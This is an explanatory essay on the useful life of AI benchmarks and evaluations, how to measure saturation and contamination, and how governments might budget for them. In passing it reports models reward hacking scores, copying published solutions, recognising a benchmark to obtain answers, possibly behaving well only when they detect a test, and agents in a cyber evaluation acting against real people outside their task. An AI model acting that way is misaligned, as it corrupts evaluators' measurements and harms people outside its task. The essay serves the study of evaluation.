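# How Long AI Evaluations Stay Useful, and How to Value Them as Public Spending

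## What an AI evaluation is and what it means for one to expire

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations are sets of questions with known answers, like an exam. In others, an AI model has to repair software or break into a mock-up of a company's computer network. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so people can compare the scores of different systems. AI companies publish benchmark results when they release a model. Governments also run evaluations, partly to learn what people could do if they misused frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time).

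The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the press has called CAISSI since October 2026. METR, a non-profit, measures how long and difficult a job an AI model can do on its own. Epoch AI is a research group whose *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so people can compare models from different years. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, runs models on existing benchmarks, as in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and posts the scores on a public dashboard.

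### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's best-known test is for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a job step by step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the whole procedure.

An evaluation begins with a set of tasks. METR has more than a hundred, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must make sense without outside knowledge of the project and have a clear success criterion that a program can check. It also needs a test environment, which is the simulated computer system, website or workplace where the agent attempts the task.

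METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and tells them to finish as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Human performance measured this way is called a human baseline. Some of METR's tasks lack one, so METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks instead. METR thinks its times are probably too long, since a contractor who has never seen the material needs longer than someone who works with it every day.

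Staff next connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the result of each action. They first test the model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. Then they launch six independent runs on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart runs.

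Scoring is only partly automatic. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, a practice researchers call reward hacking. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them and correct the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks and human baselines already exist.

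To turn a thousand passes and failures into one number, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In a technical note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula for the task length at which a model succeeds with probability p:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, its "50% time horizon", and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time. Success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

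The last step in an evaluation is to report the results to someone who has a decision to make. METR prioritizes models whose results bear on the risks of AI acting autonomously, and publishes its estimates once a model is public. Companies also use their own results. OpenAI, for example, considers evaluation scores when deciding whether and how to release a model. An evaluation that informs no decision may still be good science, but it is hard to say what a government would get by paying for it.

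### The kinds of test

METR's evaluation uses agent tasks. Question sets are simpler. Examples include Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level science questions. Writing good questions takes experts, but testing another model on them takes little human work.

Dangerous-capability tests check for abilities that could do serious harm. They are defined by that purpose and may use questions or agent tasks. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. On 1 December 2026 it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2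 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, responded to that result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. In the test, UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore evidence about what the underlying model can do against a network of this kind, but not evidence that a member of the public could do the same with the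 released product.

Trials with human participants measure how much AI changes what people achieve. In the standard design, researchers give volunteers a task, let a random half of them use an AI model, and compare the two groups. This is closer to the way people use AI than a test in which the model works alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that most widely used benchmarks leave people out, although people supervise and steer the system in many real deployments. Trials with participants are slow, however, because researchers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

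### Three things that expire

Someone who calls an evaluation out of date could mean the test, the result for a particular model, or the organisation's ability to test at all. These age at different speeds, and spending money to renew one may not renew the others.

A test has expired when its buyer can no longer use it to answer the question they bought it to answer. Its useful life is the time until then. One common cause is saturation, when the best models score so close together, near the highest attainable score, that the test no longer separates them. Another is contamination, when a model is exposed to the test material, or something close to it, before or during the test, so its score overstates its ability. OpenAI compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam.

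SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It is a set of 500 real software faults that a model has to fix, which OpenAI published in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned it eighteen months later. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, leaving little room for improvement above 80.9%. There was also evidence that some passes weren't legitimate. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

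OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation about five months later. The best score on the public part of the new benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI named no replacement this time.

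An evaluation can expire for some users and models but stay useful for others. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, but by its February progress report it was already calling the new suite "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The same tasks still work well for weaker models, such as a cheap one that a public agency is considering buying.

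A result can expire even when the test still works. UK AISI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on Zero Energy, and the model failed every attempt. That is still true of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a minister who relied on that result alone to judge what AI could do to a well-defended network would have been badly wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra existed. Published figures also change because testers find mistakes. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

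Some results stay useful after the test that produced them expires. When METR introduced its new tasks, it recalculated how fast time horizons had grown since 2019 and again found that they doubled every 196 days (METR, 2026). This agreement is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the new calculation reused the old measurements for the three earliest models. Still, a trend may be more useful to a forecaster, and for longer, than any single score.

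An organisation's ability to test consists of its staff, its secure computers, its methods, and the permission of AI companies to examine their models. It can lose that ability suddenly. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because it could not run them safely, although it still had its staff, and its test questions and earlier results were unaffected. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced on 1 October that most work could resume, after several teams had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how they design evaluations.

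Permission is the part a tester controls least. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then used its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could check much less of the reasoning.

The ability to design tests, however, can last through many generations of them. METR has repeatedly replaced its tasks and is still doing so. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update uses more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. One new task was to design an evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs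 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, then, AI models still can't easily replace people who know how to design a good test.

### Capital, operating cost and depreciation

A taxi driver buys a car once and uses it for years, so the car is capital. Fuel and insurance are operating costs, which recur every year. The car also loses value as it ages, which accountants call depreciation. They spread the car's price over the years it is in use, so a $30,000 car that lasts ten years costs $3,000 a year, ignoring interest and resale value.

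The same arithmetic applies to a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark costs $1 million to build. If it stays useful for five years, it costs $200,000 a year. If it lasts eight months, the owner has to keep building replacements, at a cost of $1.5 million a year. A budget that lists only the price of the first benchmark would show $1 million in both cases.

A treasury cares about this for practical reasons. The British Treasury sets separate limits for capital and day-to-day spending, and a department can't simply use its capital money to pay wages. Governments are often more willing to borrow for investment, reasoning that future taxpayers will share the benefits. International rules for national accounts generally count something as a fixed asset only if producers use it for more than a year. A benchmark that saturates in eight months would not meet that condition.

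Misclassifying evaluation spending causes damage in either direction. A ministry that pays for a benchmark with a one-off capital grant, expecting it to last five years, will have an obsolete test after a few months and no budget for the next one. If it instead treats everything as yearly spending, each round of cuts puts funding for secure computers and experienced staff at risk, along with funding for things that do need to be bought again every year.

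Stanford HAI writes in the chapter highlights of the AI Index 2026, "Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Yet people who want more evaluation often call it infrastructure, a word that suggests something as lasting as roads and water pipes. The AI Accelerator Institute, an industry publisher, tells companies that their evaluation infrastructure will outlast model rankings. Others go further and tell governments that such spending pays off whichever forecast of AI proves right.

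The body of the same chapter makes a milder claim, that harder tests often remain useful "for only a few years". The difference matters greatly to a treasury, because a test that lasts three years is an asset much like a laptop, while one that lasts six months is closer to a consumable. Individual cases fall in between. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in January 2025, and by late 2026 the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis listed it among "legacy" evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, though a refined version, HLE-Diamond, was still in the firm's main index. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated.

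So the budget holder's question is how much evaluation spending buys something that lasts, how much buys something that needs replacing within months or a few years, and whether the answers people get in the meantime are worth the total cost.

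## How to measure how long a test stays useful

A budget holder who wants to spread a test's price over its useful life has to know when that life ends, but informed people disagree about this even for famous tests. Akhtar and colleagues, who found nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated, used a formula that turns a leaderboard's scores into a number between 0 and 1. The higher the number, the harder it is to tell the best models apart.

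### The saturation index, step by step

The formula uses the highest model score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, both expressed as fractions. Akhtar and colleagues chose the top five models because most of their benchmarks had scores for five to seven recent, capable models.

The next ingredient is the number of questions, n. A model's score depends partly on luck, since another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different result, and luck matters less on a longer test. Statisticians would normally use n itself to work out how much less. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20:

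effective size = n^0.5

Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Using the raw number of questions would have made the largest benchmarks seem able to tell almost any two models apart.

The effective size determines the standard error of the difference, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would produce between two equally good models:

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n^0.5 + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^0.5]

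Dividing the actual gap by this standard error gives the normalised range, R, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

S = exp(−R²)

If all five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to luck, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and above that very high. They count a benchmark as saturated if its index is 0.7 or above.

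Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth best 0.86 on a 400-question test. The effective size is 20 and the standard error is √(0.09/20 + 0.1204/20), or about 0.103. R is then 0.04/0.103, or 0.39, and the index is exp(−0.152), or about 0.86, which is high. If the test has 10,000 questions and the scores are the same, the effective size is 100, the standard error is 0.046 and R is 0.87. The index drops to about 0.47, which is moderate.

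These results depend heavily on the square root. If we use the ordinary standard error for the 400-question test, with n instead of n^0.5, R rises to 1.74 and the index falls to 0.05, which is low. If we ignore the number of questions altogether, the index is 0.99, which is very high. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root as a compromise between these two extremes, and it rates the same leaderboard as high.

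They found that such choices barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated (the rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.92), but changed their categories a lot. Only 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when the calculation used the top three models instead of the top five, 23% when it ignored test size, and 18% when it used n in full. Most of the moves were to a neighbouring category, but even a move between "moderate" and "high" can change whether a benchmark counts as alive or saturated. The index is therefore decent for comparing benchmarks with each other, but poor for deciding whether a particular one has expired.

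The formula is also narrower than the definition of saturation, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the highest attainable score. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, gets an index of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, gets 0.92 with its top five models between 98.2% and 99.2%. A buyer should treat these two tests very differently, because models have almost nothing left to gain on MATH-500, while LiveBench could start distinguishing between them again after the next advance. Akhtar and colleagues call the LiveBench situation stagnation, and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

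### What 60 benchmarks show about age

Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, and required those from the developers' reports to appear in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, and a second person reviewed every entry. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to 114 months.

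Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index, including 14 with a very high one. The share that were saturated was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months.

That difference is surprisingly small and isn't statistically significant. In a sample this small, a few benchmarks changing category would erase it. If tests wore out at a steady rate, nearly all the five-year-old ones should have been saturated. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest, so many tests may saturate within their first two years while the rest last much longer.

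Selection could produce the same pattern, though. Developers stop reporting benchmarks that are no longer informative, and an abandoned benchmark is less likely to have a current leaderboard or appear in five reports. The old benchmarks in the sample may therefore be unusually durable. Akhtar and colleagues looked at each leaderboard only once, so their data can't show whether selection explains the pattern. A study of lifetimes would have to record the date each benchmark crossed a threshold and keep abandoned benchmarks in the sample.

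They also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, even when they analysed many properties together. But part of that result comes from the formula. In the worked example, increasing the number of questions from 400 to 10,000 cut the index from 0.86 to 0.47 with no change in the scores. More questions do help testers detect small differences, but a longer test won't necessarily take models longer to beat.

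Private test sets, whose questions the owner keeps secret, gave no detectable protection. I would put little weight on this, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect any but a very large effect.

### How long five well-known tests lasted

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, was published in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 38.8%. One view is that it stayed useful for about a year, because it was very hard for models in early 2024 and they were close to saturating it in early 2025. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says it stayed useful until the winter of 2025, two years after publication. He agrees that scores jumped around the release of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, but doesn't think the jump ended the test's usefulness.

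The saturation index gives some support to the later date. The five best models in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.80 by their formula. (Their table lists 564 questions, which looks too high, since the Diamond set is usually said to have 198. Using 198 would give an index of 0.88, which is in the same category.) By that standard, GPQA had expired by the time it was about two years old, though a single leaderboard can't show whether it expired earlier.

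METR's time-horizon suite shows that extending a test can keep it useful for only a short time. METR released the first version in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour. By the end of that year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, with an upper limit of about 21 hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered, so succeeding at one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly.

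In late January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of those. The new tasks made the results more precise, lowering the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

About three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate, a higher ratio than before the enlargement. Understanding AI, a newsletter, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of hard tasks. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest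 software tasks at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that colleagues could write new software tasks of the same kind fast enough to keep up through 2026.

The newer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November leave models more room to improve, but models are already getting better at some of them. METR rated models' attempts to design an evaluation "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. Nobody has yet shown that the new tasks will stay useful for years.

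FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in 2024, and its makers put a lot of effort into making it last. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but had expected only 32% by the end of the year. FrontierMath was therefore useful for comparing frontier models for about two years at most. Epoch AI now also runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that no mathematician has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

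Humanity's Last Exam started even lower. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 used tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the exam has clearly lost most of its headroom in 22 months.

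Akhtar and colleagues had given this exam an index of only 0.22, because 11.4 percentage points separated the top five models, but Artificial Analysis still put it on its legacy list. A low index describes the leaderboard on the day it is calculated, and is little help in predicting how long the benchmark will stay useful.

The refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). The original started with 92 points of headroom and the refined version had at most 32 left that month, so a buyer shouldn't expect it to last as long.

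The Remote Labor Index is the youngest of the five tests and has the most room for scores to rise. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Leading models still differ by about 20 points, so the index is not yet close to saturation, but another year with the same gain would raise the top score to about 80%.

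### Different questions end a test at different times

A test can become less useful for one purpose and more useful for another. In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index could be cited as evidence that AI agents were unable to do most freelance projects to a professional standard. The best score is now 41.3%, so that argument is much weaker. But the index is now more useful for ranking the leading models, because there is a wide gap between their scores.

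A test usually stops being useful for ruling out a danger before it stops being useful for other purposes. A government that wants to show that no model can yet do something harmful needs a test that the best models fail. Once those models start to pass the hardest tasks, their failures on other tasks offer little reassurance. For example, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so the test suite could not rule out that the model would complete a 60-hour job half the time.

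Anthropic ran into this problem when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model maxed out the tests that the company had used to rule out a high level of research ability in earlier models. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a survey of a developer's staff than a test that the model visibly fails.

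If a model fails all 20 of 20 independent tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit may be low enough when the risk is a minor nuisance, but it is too high when the risk is help with a serious attack, because an attacker can try repeatedly.

A test can be used to rank models for longer, until the leaders' scores bunch together. It can confirm that a model has mastered a task only around then, because mastery is shown by a score near the ceiling. For example, a hospital that needs a model to extract dosages reliably from its records would want to see its test saturate. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

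The number of tasks limits this use as well. If a model passes 300 sound tasks out of 300, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than 1% of similar ones. If it passes 30 out of 30, the tester can only be that confident that it fails fewer than about 10%. METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, partly because that would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could change the answer.

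The best available model can also fall short of what a job requires. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An agency could use that index to shortlist models, but it would need to test them on its own work to decide whether to buy any.

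Old measurements stay useful longest for forecasters, because forecasters need the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

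That check covers errors in the human times, but the choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks were the same. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters can be confident that horizons have grown very quickly, but less so about the exact rate.

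### Estimating the life of a new test

A funder can't know a test's useful life in advance, but can estimate a defensible range. Suppose an agency wants a benchmark of 1,000 office tasks that will take six months to build (these figures are invented).

The agency should start by writing down the question it wants the test to answer and the score at which the test will no longer answer it. If it wants to rank the best models, it might decide that the test stops being useful when the top score comes within ten points of the ceiling. If it wants to claim that no model does this work well, it might drop the claim once a model scores 35%. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the agency should set them before it sees any results.

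Next the agency needs the ceiling, which is rarely 100%. Staff can have experts audit a sample of tasks for wrong answer keys and faulty scoring. If 10% of the tasks are broken and the agency can't repair them, the ceiling is 90%, and the ranking test ends at 80%.

Then it should run a pilot with the best models it can get, good tools and a large computing budget. Burnham recommends releasing a small batch of difficult tasks before spending months on the rest. Tom Adamczewski, Burnham's colleague at Epoch AI, learned why this matters while building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models must recreate existing programs without seeing their source code. Models could already do many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out, and Adamczewski was unsure whether they could do the hardest ones with a larger budget. A pilot with too little computing can make a test look harder, and so longer-lived,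 than it is. Suppose the best model scores 20% in the agency's pilot.

The last ingredient is a rate of progress, and the histories of comparable tests supply several. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommended and then dropped, rose by about seven points a month. On Humanity's Last Exam the average was about three, and on GPQA Diamond about two. Dividing the distance to each threshold by these rates, and subtracting the six months of building, gives the following:

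| Question | 7 points a month | 3 points a month | 2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the best models is ahead? (ends at 80%) | ends 2.6 months after release | ends after 14 months | ends after 24 months |
| Can the agency still say that no model does this work well? (ends at 35%) | ends before release | ends before release | ends after 1.5 months |
| Has a model mastered these tasks? (answerable at about 90%) | from month 4 | from month 17 | from month 29 |

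The agency should budget for a ranking test that lasts between about three months and two years. If the purpose is to rule something out, the agency probably shouldn't build this benchmark and needs harder tasks or a faster way to build them.

This range rests on three precedents, so it is not a probability interval. Scores also rise unevenly. A single new model can bring a gain as large as the 20 points that separate Claude Fable 5.2 from Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, which would use up a third of the ranking test's life in a day. A pilot score of zero is especially hard to interpret, because even if a model fails every task, the next release may pass many of them. Easier versions of the same tasks can help show how close a model is to passing.

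The agency can narrow the range by repeating the calculation after each major model release. It can also calculate the saturation index each time, as long as it fixes the settings in advance and publishes the underlying scores. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write the criteria for revising or retiring a benchmark before they release it. In this example, a replacement would also take six months to build, so work on it would have to begin when the best model reaches 62% if scores rise three points a month, or 38% if they rise seven points a month.

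## Why tests lose value and what slows it

When scores on a test rise, its owner has to find out why before deciding what to do. If models have learned to do the tasks, the owner needs harder ones. If models have seen the answers, new questions of the same difficulty may be enough. If the scoring program rejects correct answers, an engineer may be able to fix it without writing new questions.

### Real gains and practice for the exam

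Real gains in capability show up on new tasks that models can't have seen, and on unrelated tests of the same skill. One example is MirrorCode, a program-rewriting benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions failed one of 2,001 checks.

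Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the whole benchmark, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, while Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models work without internet access, and Epoch AI hides about a third of the checks from them, so they can't pass by copying the expected outputs. The original programs are open source, so models may still have seen them in training. But models recreated several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed at others they seemed to remember. Memory may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

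Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its actual questions. The model then improves more at that type of task than at the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A score that rises faster on a famous test than on an obscure test of the same skill suggests that this has happened.

On Epoch AI's podcast in 2026, Greg Burnham said this had happened "somewhat" to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure general reasoning. He was giving an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but outsiders will rarely get better evidence while companies keep their training tasks secret. Burnham prefers to keep Epoch AI's own chess-puzzle benchmark fairly obscure so that developers have less reason to train for it. Even a completely secret test can lose value, because a company may happen to buy training tasks that resemble it.

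### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, had two problems that pushed scores in opposite directions. The bugs come from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

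The faulty tests made scores too low. OpenAI had tried to prevent this in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and OpenAI kept only 500. For its later audit, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmer had fixed three and the tests checked all three. A further 5.1% had other defects. Since OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, the total of 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.

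Scores were too high because training had exposed models to the tasks. The problems and their fixes are public, and many companies train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of the software.

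OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its fix after seeing only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix during these conversations and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI published examples but not how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for memorization.

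It could be large, though. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. That doesn't prove the rise came from memory, but a buyer comparing two models a few points apart couldn't have ruled out memory as the explanation.

The two problems also made each other worse. If a faulty hidden test requires the function name used in the original fix, a model that remembers the fix can pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it would fail.

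Contamination and faulty tasks still need different remedies. OpenAI found less contamination in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. But about 30% of its tasks were broken, and some of the faults inflated scores. In the second audit, OpenAI's engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents doing the same review put the figure at 4.1%.

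### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answers during the test. CAISI points out that this can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model, so checking the model's training data isn't enough. The evidence is in the transcript, which shows the pages the model opened.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines such transcripts for six sets of medical questions. Most of its results come from Alibaba's agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the agent came across pages containing both the question and the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). On the newer MedXpertQA, it did so for 23 of 2,450 (about 1%). When the agent found a MedMCQA answer this way, it was nearly always right.

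Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers inflated scores by no more than 4%, much less than a figure like 24% might suggest, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One likely reason the effect was so small is that the agent could have answered many of the questions without the leaked answers, since it got 72% of the MedMCQA questions right with web search turned off. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaked answers are equally hard.

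The amount of leakage depends on the agent as well as the test. On MedQA, another older set, Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers for 34 of 1,273 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Answers can also leak from sources other than the internet. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings, before OpenAI did, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own change histories.

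Successful cheating was rare in government tests in 2025. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for cheating that year and found that models had solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by looking up newer code in at least 0.1% of runs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models succeeded by finding a published solution in at least 0.3% of runs. Both figures are minimums because the search tool could miss cases. Only o3 and GPT-5 cheated successfully on Cybench, and they were among the more capable models in the sample, so better models may be better at finding leaks.

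### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and even identify the test. In 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and obtained the answers without doing the research.

Anthropic found 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight of them, so its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

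Recognition matters more in tests of behaviour. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will break a rule to help it finish a job. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the tester learns little about what it will do at work. The model's written reasoning may mention the test, or its behaviour may change as the tester makes the scenario more realistic. If the model recognises the test without writing about it, the tester can rely only on changes in behaviour, which are expensive to look for.

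### Old results that are too low

A model's score can also rise after release without any change to the model, because testers find better prompts, connect it to better tools or let it work for longer. The old result then understates what the model can do, and the simplest way to check is to test the same model again.

Wang and colleagues note that Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without web access and 38.6% with it. Grok 4 Heavy, which uses more computing power, reached 44.4%. Some of the gain from searching may come from leaked answers, but an agency that had seen only the 25.4% score would have badly underestimated the product.

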